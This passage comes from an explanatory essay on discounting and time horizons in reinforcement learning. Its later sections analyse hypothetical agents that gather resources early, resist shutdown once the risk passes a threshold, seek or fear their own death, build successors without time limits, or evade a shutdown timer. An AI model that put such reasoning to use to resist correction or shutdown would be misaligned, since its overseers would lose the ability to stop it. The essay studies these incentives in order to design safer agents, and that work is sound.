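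*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes lower discount factors as more stable in complicated tasks. It adds that an undiscounted total gives an agent no incentive to reach a goal sooner if the reward is the same no matter when the agent reaches it.

Discounting does not always change which policy is best. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, cite a 1962 result by David Blackwell that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the policy that is best under discounting also has the highest undiscounted total. In their smallest example, going left yields 0.5 at each of two steps, while going right yields 0 and then 2. Right has the higher total, but the discounted values are 0.5 + 0.5γ for left and 2γ for right, so an agent with γ below 1/3 goes left.

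In another example, an agent on a grid loses 1 per step until it reaches a wall, except in a puddle, where it loses only 0.5. The best total is −6.5. With a discount factor γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11.

Tessler and Mannor then trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot on runs of up to 1,000 steps. They trained it five times with each of eight discount factors and scored each result by the undiscounted total. They also tested a remedy in which a second network learns a substitute reward by comparing recorded runs. The network adjusts the substitute so that runs with a higher undiscounted total of the original reward also have a higher discounted total of the substitute. Such a substitute exists for any discount factor γ above zero, because dividing the original reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discount.

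| γ in training | Average score, original reward | Average score, substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |

With the original reward, training on the true objective (γ = 1) gave less than half the best score. Tessler and Mannor attribute the lower scores to unstable learning when γ is above 0.99 and short-sighted planning when it is below. The substitute reward helped with short-sighted planning but not with instability. Its biggest gains came at γ = 0.98 and 0.97, while the gain at 0.99 was smaller than the spread between training runs.

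*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which raising γ as far as training allows, as Blackwell's result suggests, never helps. An agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from a first state to a second. From there it can finish, for another reward of −1, or return to the first state, for a reward of γ. Finishing gives an undiscounted total of −2. Each round of circling lowers the undiscounted total by 1 − γ, so circling forever lowers it without limit. But the discounted value of circling forever is −1, which is higher than the −1 − γ for finishing, so an agent that maximizes discounted value never finishes, however close γ is to 1.

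The example works because the reward changes with γ. If the reward is fixed at 0.99, any γ above about 0.997 makes finishing the better policy, as Blackwell's result implies. The example also works only if the future is endless. In an equally weighted window of 100 steps, circling loses only 0.5 and finishing loses 2, so circling is the right choice.

Yin and colleagues' first fix is to assign a value to the finish, which is normally worth zero. In the example, a value of 2/γ raises the value of finishing to −1 + γ and makes it the better policy. They also prove more general conditions for problems where actions have predictable results and every step before the end has the same reward r. The critical value for the finish is then r/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving r forever. For positive r, the discounted and undiscounted rankings agree if the finish is worth less than this and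 are opposite if it is worth more. For negative r, they agree if the finish is worth more.

The guarantees are weaker when rewards vary. If all rewards are positive, a low enough value for the finish ensures that the best policy under discounting also maximizes the undiscounted total. If all rewards are negative, a high enough value for the finish guarantees only that the discounted agent avoids the worst policy.

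The result for constant rewards was tested by training agents to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. In this setting, the critical value for the terminal state is 100. With the usual terminal value of zero, one standard algorithm learned to balance the pole for all 500 steps. With a terminal value of 100.1, it learned to drop the pole within ten steps.

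Their second repair adjusts the rewards in recorded runs so that discounted totals have the same order as undiscounted ones. At γ = 0.97, it improved performance in every experiment, and in two versions of a moon-landing task it brought the results close to those for γ = 0.99.

Li and colleagues used longer tasks, in which a simulated robot had up to 2,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a thousand steps ahead counts for about 0.00004. In the first task, the robot had to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. In the second, each zone also had a deadline, and missing a deadline ended the run. In the third, the robot had to make six zones the same colour, and each visit to a zone changed its colour.

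They first trained PPO, a standard algorithm, at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. The discounted versions achieved higher undiscounted scores on all three tasks. They then modified PPO to predict how uncertain each future total was and to learn more cautiously where the uncertainty was high. A third system had a hand-designed split between one part that chose the next zone, with no discount, and another that steered towards it. The table shows the average undiscounted score of each system, over five trained policies and 100 random maps.

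| System | Visit 15 zones | With deadlines | Match colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 |
| Zone chooser, γ = 1 | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 |

The deadlines task gives the clearest evidence that discounting does harm. On one difficult map with two zones about to expire, discounted PPO always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its runs soon failed. The modified version with γ = 1 went straight to the urgent zones every time. When Li and colleagues rescored the results with γ = 0.99, discounted PPO beat the zone chooser on this task by 1.12 to 0.91, so it had learned its own objective well. In the colour task the zone chooser won on both measures, which means its advantage there came at least partly from its design.

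### Current practice with language-model agents

Published methods for training language models now mostly leave out the discount. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each token is one action, the reward typically comes only at the end, and γ is commonly 1 because every response has a finite length. Even a per-token discount as mild as γ = 0.999 would shrink a reward 10,000 tokens away to less than 0.00005 of its full value. When only the last step has a reward, the equal-weight sum is just the score of the finished response.

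Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained tool-using agents to carry out multi-turn tasks across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, their method reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewards any change in the fraction passed. It adds up these rewards without discounting (γ = 1), which is safe because the number of turns is limited.

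Their results also suggest that discounting can hurt performance. They gave the same progress rewards to another method, GiGPO, and kept its default γ of 0.95. With the largest of three models, GiGPO completed 57% of the tasks in the standard test. GRPO, a common method that rewards only final success, completed 75%, and ProCredit completed 79%. Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's low score to its discount. When they discounted the rewards in their own method, the agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks, and results were worse at all three model sizes.

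Some recent work does discount rewards, often to make models finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as a finite sequence of steps with a discount factor γ below 1. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts turn by turn so that the order of the turns matters. In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". It used fewer turns when γ was lower, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns that repeated halving requires.

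Methods in this literature therefore usually, but not always, give equal weight to the timesteps within a task. Published methods don't establish what the largest AI companies do with their own models. Training with γ = 1 also doesn't mean that the finished model gives equal weight to every future day, since each training run covers a single task.

Without a discount, designers need another way to keep agents from taking too long. According to *GEM*, earlier work with GRPO did this by tuning the maximum number of turns.

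## Investing early and harvesting late

Without a discount, a late gain counts as much as an immediate one. This matters most for an agent that can build up resources such as money, machinery or computing power before using them.

### A stock that can grow

Suppose an agent starts with a stock of 1 and has ten steps. At each step it can either harvest, which yields a value equal to the stock and leaves the stock unchanged, or grow the stock by 50%, which yields nothing at that step. A workshop that spends each month either making goods or expanding is a rough example.

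Every total is proportional to the stock, so backward induction needs only one number per step. Let c(n) be the most that the agent can collect from each unit of stock with n steps left. Then

c(n) = max[1 + c(n − 1), 1.5 × c(n − 1)], with c(0) = 0

The first option is to harvest and the second is to grow.

| Steps left | Harvest now | Grow now | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Harvest |
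| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Harvest |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Grow |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | Grow |
| 10 | 35.2 | 51.3 | Grow |

The agent therefore grows the stock for seven steps, to about 17.1, and then harvests it three times, for a total of about 51.3. Growing once more at step 8 and harvesting twice gives the same total. Harvesting at every step gives 10.

Growing for one step gives up that step's harvest and makes every later harvest 50% larger, so it is worthwhile when more than two harvests will follow, or more than 1/r for a growth rate of r. The length of the harvest therefore depends on the growth rate, not on the window. Even in a window of 20 steps, the agent grows for 17 and harvests for only three, collecting about 2,956. At a growth rate of 5%, an agent with ten steps never invests, while one with 100 steps grows its stock for 79 and harvests for 21.

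Discounting can make the agent harvest early instead of investing. With γ = 0.6, delaying a harvest by one step multiplies the stock by 1.5 and the weight by 0.6, so the harvest is worth only 0.9 times as much. The agent therefore harvests from the start and collects a discounted total of 2.48, compared with 0.94 for the seven-step plan. In a ten-step window, investing raises the discounted total only when γ exceeds a threshold slightly above two thirds.

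### Spreading the harvest

In this model a harvest of 20 is worth twice as much as a harvest of 10, so the agent loses nothing by leaving seven steps empty. With diminishing returns, empty steps would reduce the total value. Let u(t) be the logarithm of the amount harvested, and let the agent divide each step between investing and harvesting. If it spends a fraction a of a step harvesting, it collects a times the stock, and the stock grows by (1 − a) times 50%.

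With n steps left, each of the n − 1 later logarithms rises by the same amount as the logarithm of the stock. The agent therefore chooses a to maximise

log a + (n − 1) log(1.5 − 0.5a)

which gives a = 3/n, or the whole step when three or fewer remain. It harvests 0.3 at the first step and half as much again at each step after that, until it reaches 5.1 at step 8 and stays there. The total harvest is about 25, roughly half of what the original agent collects, but no step goes without.

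Even when the agent spreads out the harvest, the last three steps supply about 60% of the total. If u(t) is the square root of the harvest, so that returns diminish more slowly, the agent spends under 4% of the first step on harvesting.

### An uncertain end date

So far, the agent has known that the run would reach step 10. If the run might stop early, a constant chance of stopping after each step acts as a discount. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists this as one of the uses of the discount factor. A 40% chance of stopping after each step makes the agent harvest from the start, just as γ = 0.6 does.

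A smaller risk of stopping early may not change which plan is best, but it can still make most runs yield nothing. With a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the best plan is still to grow for seven steps and harvest for three. Its expected total is 22.1, compared with 6.5 for harvesting at every step. But the agent has only a 48% chance of reaching its first harvest, and it collects nothing if it stops before then.

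Risky growth leads to the same result. Suppose growing triples the stock half the time and destroys it the other half. The average growth is 50%, so an agent that maximises the expected sum values this gamble the same as safe growth. After seven such gambles, an average of one run in 128 ends with 2,187 times the starting stock, and the others end with nothing. An agent that valued harvests logarithmically would refuse the gamble, because a harvest of zero would have a value of minus infinity.

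### A window that moves forward

A designer who doesn't want to fix an end date might tell the agent to maximise value over "the next ten steps" and renew the window at every step. The agent then always has ten steps left, and the best action with ten steps left is to grow, so it grows the stock forever and never harvests. At every step it plans three harvests, but the first is always seven steps away.

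Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example with a two-step window. The agent can collect a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one, and the rewards approach 1 without reaching it. At the first step it plans to wait once and then collect 2/3. At the second step it sees a better reward one step later, so it waits again, and this repeats forever. An agent with a constant discount factor below 1 eventually stops waiting in this example, because the improvements shrink until the discount outweighs them. In the stock model, such an agent would not always stop. If the stock can grow by 50% per step forever and γ is above two thirds, every further delay raises the discounted total, so there is no best time to begin harvesting.

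Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent is sure to avoid such changes of plan only if its weights on the remaining steps stay in the same proportions as time passes. A fixed window and an uncertain end date both meet this condition, but a moving window does not.

An agent can also keep putting off the move to a better reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an experiment in which a planning agent takes a small instant reward at every step, each time planning to leave at the next step for a better delayed reward.

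An agent could try to avoid the problem by predicting its own later choices. If it expects to keep growing the stock forever, it must harvest now to get anything within its window, so it should harvest. But if it expects to harvest at every later step, growing now yields 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 instead of 10, so it should grow. Each prediction leads the agent to make the opposite choice now, so neither is consistent with how it chooses. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) raises a more basic difficulty. To take account of tomorrow's choice, an agent must look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. Repeating the argument pushes the horizon into the distant future, so the agent no longer has a moving window.

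Moving windows are nevertheless common. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. They say this seems to cause serious problems only rarely, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

### What loses its value near the end

With a fixed window, the agent stops investing near the end in anything whose benefits arrive later. Reorganising the mailroom or servicing a machine stops being worthwhile once too few steps remain for the benefits to outweigh the effort. The same applies to training a colleague, keeping clear records and maintaining a good reputation, unless they count directly towards the objective.

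As time runs out, the agent also avoids starting tasks it can't finish. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 in two corners, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. When both corners were out of reach, an agent that knew the remaining time stayed where it was, while an agent without that information still set off for the nearest corner.

For tasks that continue past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the state in which time runs out. With this correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. But the estimate has to be reasonable. In the stock model, crediting the agent with more than 2 for each unit left after step 10 makes it grow the stock at all ten steps and harvest nothing.

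Cooperation can also unravel from the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. In a game of ten rounds, cooperating could be worthwhile if it led the other player to cooperate later. But nothing follows round 10, so both players defect there. Cooperating in round 9 can't change that, so both defect in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had always cooperated.

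According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, this argument assumes that the players know exactly how many rounds there are, and that each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It also assumes that they keep these beliefs despite contrary evidence, so that after eight rounds of mutual cooperation each still expects the other to defect in the ninth. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions undermine themselves, since a player who could make the other doubt her rationality might leave both better off. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in a natural class of games where players can see all earlier moves. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma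 falls outside that class because the players move simultaneously, but backward induction rules out cooperation in the same way when they alternate moves.

A small doubt about the other player is enough to break this chain of reasoning. Suppose a player thinks the other either always defects or cooperates until someone defects against her. Against the constant defector, cooperating in the first round loses 1 point. Against the conditional cooperator, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last gains 18 points over defecting from the start. So cooperation is the better opening if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above 1 in 19. In a game of 100 rounds, the threshold falls to 1 in 199. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a more general result from 1982, that this kind of uncertainty sustains cooperation even between rational players if the game is long enough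 and the payoffs meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people behave much the same in long games whether or not the length is known, except in the last few rounds.

An uncertain end date therefore makes the agent less willing to wait for a harvest, but it can help sustain cooperation by removing the known last round from which the unravelling starts. With the payoffs above and no fixed last round, two players who punish any defection with permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half.

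### The middle of a long window

Economists have studied a related pattern since the 1920s. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace it to Frank Ramsey and John von Neumann. The name "turnpike", an American word for a highway, comes from a book chapter by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, who compared long-run growth to a drive between two towns. The driver keeps to minor roads on a short trip, but is better off taking the turnpike on a long one, even if this adds some distance at each end.

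Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, gives an example in which an investor maximizes the equally weighted sum of the logarithm of spending over a fixed number of periods. The investor puts x into a company, gets back 5x^0.34 one period later, and divides that money between spending and the next investment. The investor spends everything by the last period, but keeps the investment near 2.23 for most of the window. At that level, investing one more unit returns exactly one more unit, so steady spending is at its maximum of about 4.34. When Grüne lengthens the window from 5 periods to 19, the extra periods all fall in the middle, near this level.

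The turnpike property means that, for any chosen distance from the steady level, the number of steps the best path spends further away than that has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T. In a stronger version, the path's distance from the steady level shrinks exponentially inwards from either end. Trélat and Zuazua prove this for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the agent can steer the system to any state. For nonlinear problems, their result holds only near the turnpike. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) adds that the global property generally fails without the classical assumptions, and that different starting points may then lead to different steady states, with sometimes no steady state that attracts every best path.

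The growing stock has no steady level because its growth never slows. Its turnpike is the path of fastest growth, which is what Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow originally meant by the term. In both cases, watching the agent only in the middle of a long window reveals little about what it will do near the end. For example, the investor who keeps 2.23 invested for years is following a plan that ends with nothing invested.

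### When an agent gathers resources early

In the stock model, the decision to grow doesn't depend on what the agent harvests. If value rises in proportion to the stock, an agent that delivers letters and an agent that makes medicines both expand first. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent that plans to harvest late also has a reason to avoid shutdown before then.

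This result doesn't require an equal-weight sum. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that cares only about the final state of a world made up of separate regions. The agent can use resources in any region, and some actions produce more resources. A course of action is a "cheap lunch" in this model if it needs resources but doesn't use them up, and produces new ones along the way. An example is building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, adding a cheap lunch there never lowers the value it can reach, provided the cheap lunch uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves free. The agent then has no reason to leave the region alone unless its objective gives it one. Both final-state scoring and equal weighting favour gathering resources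 early because neither penalises delay.

Researchers dispute how much this model shows about real systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* uses it as one of two main cases in a critique of such theorems. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the model depends on specific rules for how regions and resources change. Tarsney still finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if many agents would pursue power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

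*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the extra options that come with more resources never lower the best expected value if the old options remain available and just as valuable. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. In the stock model, suppose that each time the agent grows its stock, there is a one-in-five chance that other people respond by taking all of it. The agent then grows its stock for four steps instead of seven, and its expected total is 12.4, only a little better than the 10 from harvesting throughout. If the chance is above one in three, it never grows the stock.

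Limits on the stock or on the value of each step also shorten the investment phase. If the stock can't exceed 5, the agent in a 10-step window grows it for four steps and harvests for the other six. In a 100-step window, it still invests for only four. If a step is worth 1 whenever the harvest is at least 1, however large, the agent harvests from the start. It might still build a reserve if the stock could shrink by accident.

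Empty early steps lower the total under an event-based measure. Under an evaluator-based measure, however, the person at step 1 may already give credit for the future harvest, so waiting may not lower the total, and the agent may have reason to save resources for later principals (the people it will serve at later steps).

People may also object to the stockpile. If the person at each step lowers the mark by half the size of the stock, whether the agent harvests or grows, the agent grows for five steps instead of seven. The penalty at each step would have to exceed about 78% of the stock to stop the agent from growing at all in a ten-step window, because the agent weighs each objection against all the larger harvests that follow.

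## Survival, shutdown and the end of the window

An agent that collects nothing while it is off has a reason to stay on. With an event-based measure, a shutdown just before step t reduces the expected total by W(t, s) minus whatever would accrue without the agent, where W(t, s) is the most the agent could still expect to collect. Suppose the office robot earns 1 at every step of a 100-step window and nobody replaces it. Shutdown then reduces the total by 100 if it happens before step 1, by 50 before step 51, by 1 before step 100, and by nothing after step 100. If a replacement would earn 0.9 per step, shutdown before step 1 reduces the total by only 10.

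On average, the remaining total falls at each step by the value the agent collects. If no step has a negative value, the total is therefore largest at the start, and it reaches zero after step T. The fall can be uneven, as in the growing-stock example, where the total stays at 51.3 for seven steps while the agent invests, then drops to 34.2, 17.1 and zero. That agent would lose as much by being shut down just before its first harvest as at the start.

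These totals determine how much the agent would give up to survive. Suppose somebody will shut the robot down now with probability p, and preventing this takes k steps that earn nothing. With n steps left, the robot expects (1 − p)n if it carries on working and n − k if it protects itself first. Protection is worthwhile when

p > k/n

A defence that takes two steps is worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown exceeds a threshold, which is 2% with 100 steps left and 20% with ten left. With two left, the defence is never worthwhile. An agent with an endless future and γ = 0.95 always has a remaining total of 20, so its threshold stays at about 10%. Without discounting, an endless future makes the remaining total infinite, so any risk of shutdown justifies any finite delay.

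### Turner's results on power-seeking

The calculation above assumes that the robot earns something by working. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally how often it is best for an agent to avoid shutdown, if all we know is which states it can reach. They define the power of a state as the best value an agent can obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and scales the result to a value per step.

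In one example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has two positions beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in either position on the right but in only one on the left, where it can occupy the other at most every second step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. In the long run, the left-hand position where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58, and each right-hand position has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of two random rewards.

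The main argument works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best long-run outcome, exchanging the shutdown state's reward with that of a position where the agent can stay makes staying there best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and usually several. In Pac-Man, moving one way kills the player at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward should avoid immediate death, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

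They assume that the agent has a finite set of possible states, always knows which one it is in, and follows an optimal policy over an endless future. The policy depends on the state, not the step number. Their general result about shutdown concerns the long-run average reward, which ignores anything the agent collects before it settles into its final pattern of behaviour. Some of their other results hold for every discount factor γ, but require symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

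A finite window falls outside this framework. Adding the step number to the state doesn't help, because no state can then recur inside the window and every policy earns zero after it, so the long-run average would be zero for all of them. In the junction example, the horizon also affects how often shutdown is best. If only the next step counts, the shutdown state and the two entrances are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best a third of the time. If the long run counts instead, shutdown is best about 24% of the time.

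*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the swapping argument to discounted rewards in situations an agent didn't meet in training. In its proof, the shutdown state yields its reward only once, while the agent can return to another state and collect the reward there again, so positive rewards favor the state it can revisit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the argument about shutdown would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

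### When the agent can change the number of steps

So far, shutdown has left the window's length unchanged, and the steps after shutdown have counted as zero. If the objective instead counts only the steps when the agent is running, the agent can choose how many terms enter the sum. The sum and the average then no longer rank policies the same way.

Suppose a robot can take up to ten steps and can stop after any of them. Its first step earns a mark of 9 out of 10, and every later step would earn 5. The table also shows what happens if the designer subtracts 10 from each mark, so that 9 becomes −1 and 5 becomes −5.

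| Plan | Sum of marks | Average mark | Sum of shortfalls | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one step | 9 | **9** | **−1** | **−1** |
| Run for ten steps | **54** | 5.4 | −46 | −4.6 |

Adding a constant to the value of every step does not change which option has the highest sum when the number of steps is fixed. When the number varies, a positive constant rewards each extra step and a negative one penalises it. An agent that maximises the sum will run for as long as possible if every step has a positive value, but subtracting a constant large enough to make every value negative will lead it to stop as soon as possible.

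The average isn't affected by the choice of scale, but it rewards stopping after a good start. Another step raises the average only if its mark is higher than the average so far. If every later step earns a 5, a robot that starts with a 9 should stop at once, while a robot that starts with a 2 should run for all ten steps to bring its average up to 4.7. The robot with the bad start therefore has a stronger reason to resist shutdown.

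Averaging also becomes ambiguous when the number of steps is uncertain. Suppose a policy is equally likely to lead to one step with a mark of 10 or nine steps with marks of 0. The expected average is 5, but the expected total divided by the expected number of steps is 1.

A designer can avoid these problems by fixing T and assigning a value z to every step that the agent spends switched off. The sum and the average then rank outcomes the same way again, and the agent prefers shutdown whenever it expects the remaining steps to average less than z. However, the designer has to choose z, which usually defaults to zero if left out.

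### Death in AIXI

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI implicitly assigns death a reward of zero. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying, after which it receives no observations and can't act. They prove that an agent maximising expected value behaves exactly as if death led to a state it can never leave, with a reward of zero at every later step.

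They then consider an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death when another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting every reward down by 1 can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Their agents use a weighted sum over an endless future, but the proof depends only on the sign of the rewards, so the same reversal happens in a finite window. Adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others prevents the reversal.

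AIXI has to learn about its environment, and this can make it underestimate its risk of death. Suppose an agent initially gives equal credence to a safe world and to one with a 10% risk of death at every step. After it survives 20 steps, its credence in the dangerous world falls to about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Only death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path tends to zero whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

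Such an agent underestimates p in the earlier inequality. It would therefore do less to protect itself than the real danger warrants, but it would also take more risks.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent that prefers to be off would destroy itself as soon as it could, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct would be a significant design problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes Martin and colleagues' agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of working. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, add that an agent seeking shutdown might misbehave on purpose so that people switch it off. It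 might also do serious harm while making sure nobody could ever switch it on again.

### A shutdown timer

An ordinary finite window gives the agent no reason either to keep running or to stop after step T, because all actions after T are equally good. A shutdown timer, one of the candidate solutions to the shutdown problem that Thornley and colleagues review, adds a reason to stop.

The timer uses a reward that depends on the step number as well as the state. The designer writes one utility function for the task, covering steps 1 to T, and another for a short period afterwards, possibly a single step. The agent maximises their sum. In the second period, it gets zero if it is off and a large penalty if it is still running. Both parts refer to fixed timesteps, so the agent is time-consistent and has no reason to rewrite the second part when its deadline approaches.

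A laundry robot with a ten-minute limit earns up to 1 for each minute of folding and loses P if it is still running in minute 11. A policy with probability q of running past the limit has an expected total of at most 10 − qP. If some policy is certain to shut down in time, it earns at least zero, so the best policy has a q of at most 10/P. A penalty of 20 therefore guarantees only a 50% chance that the robot stops in time, while a penalty of 1,000 guarantees a 99% chance. If the robot can shut down on time without losing any folding, the best policy always does so.

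An agent whose goal changes when somebody presses a shutdown button may have a reason to cause or prevent the press. The laundry robot has nothing comparable to manipulate, because its deadline arrives whatever it does. It would also have no reason to corrupt its own clock, since it would then run past the limit and incur the penalty.

The timer doesn't make the robot accept an early shutdown. Suppose people will shut it down with probability p unless it spends two of its ten minutes protecting itself. It expects 10(1 − p) minutes of folding if it ignores the risk and eight if it protects itself, so it should protect itself when p is above 20%. This assumes the shutdown would come at the very start. If the shutdown is equally likely to come at any moment, and the protection begins only after the two minutes, the threshold is about 59%.

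A short window helps because some plans take longer than the window. If taking over the world requires at least a day, a robot with a ten-minute window gains nothing by starting. But a longer window makes even small defensive measures more attractive. If shutdown would come at the start, a two-minute defence is worthwhile when the risk of shutdown is above about 3% for a one-hour window, or about 0.14% for a one-day window.

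Other agents could also give the robot reasons to affect the distant future. It might build a long-lasting system that gathers resources and promise those resources to somebody who helps with the laundry now. Even if every agent had a time limit, a chain of trades between them could have the same effect. Defenders of the timer concede that it can't cancel incentives already present in the task or the environment. They claim only that it avoids the additional incentives that come with an endless horizon. A robot whose task is to imitate people, for example, might still make long-term plans because people do.

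A related worry is that the robot might build a successor with no time limit, because nothing after the deadline counts and so it has no reason to impose one. The reply is that building a successor takes effort and may hinder the task more than it helps. This is plausible while the robot still has laundry to fold. But a robot with a day-long limit that finishes by noon has no other use for the remaining time, and might build a successor for even a tiny improvement in its chances of success. One suggested remedy is to make the robot minimise its energy use once it has achieved the best possible result on the task.

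An agent that is unsure of the time may work too long if there is no penalty for passing the limit, or stop too early if there is one. With an ordinary finite window, an agent whose clock reads minute 11 might keep working in case the clock is fast, since it has nothing to lose. If the laundry robot faces a penalty of 20 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the next minute is past the limit, it expects to gain 0.9 and lose 2 by continuing, so it stops early.

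The robot might also doubt whether its shutdown will work, and arrange for something else to complete it. The proposal initially rules this out by assuming that some policy shuts down with certainty. Real hardware can always fail, so the fallback is to keep the penalty modest. If the chance of failure is one in a million and the penalty is 1,000, eliminating the risk is worth only 0.001 minutes of folding to the robot. If the penalty is a billion, it is worth 1,000 minutes, far longer than the whole task. A larger penalty therefore makes it more certain that the robot will try to stop, but also gives it a stronger incentive to control what happens afterward.

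Finally, the robot's objective gives no weight to damage that appears after the deadline. With an event-based measure, the robot could use a chemical that makes clothes easier to fold but destroys them an hour later. An evaluator-based measure might prevent this, because the person at minute 10 would mark the robot down if she foresaw the damage. Proponents of the timer defend it mainly by saying it is meant for short, limited tasks. They accept that an agent with enough time and ability to save the world would also have enough to take it over, and could do lasting damage before stopping.

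The guarantee also applies only to the best policy. Training usually finds an approximation, which might pursue longer-term goals in unfamiliar situations. Thornley and colleagues think that a timer would help, but that there may be no duration both long enough to preserve an advanced agent's capabilities and short enough to be safe.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley and colleagues propose removing the agent's preferences about when it shuts down, a condition they call Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step run. They say an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses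 between them at random.

Suppose an agent prefers a long run that makes $2 to a long run that makes $1. Under POST, it has no preference between either of these and a short run, however much money the runs make. Giving each run a single total can't produce this pattern, because if the short run had the same total as the $1 run, the agent would have to prefer the $2 run to the short one. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no expected-utility objective can represent them. Among runs of the same length, it can still add up value with equal weights.

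Real agents seldom know how long they will run, since almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley's Timestep Dominance principle applies to choices under this uncertainty. One option timestep-dominates another if its expected total is at least as high for every possible shutdown time and higher for at least one. An agent that follows the principle always prefers the dominating option.

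Suppose an agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or spend step 1 blocking it. It earns 1 at step 1 if it leaves the button alone. Whichever it chose, it earns 2 at step 2 if it is still running.

| Action | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected total |
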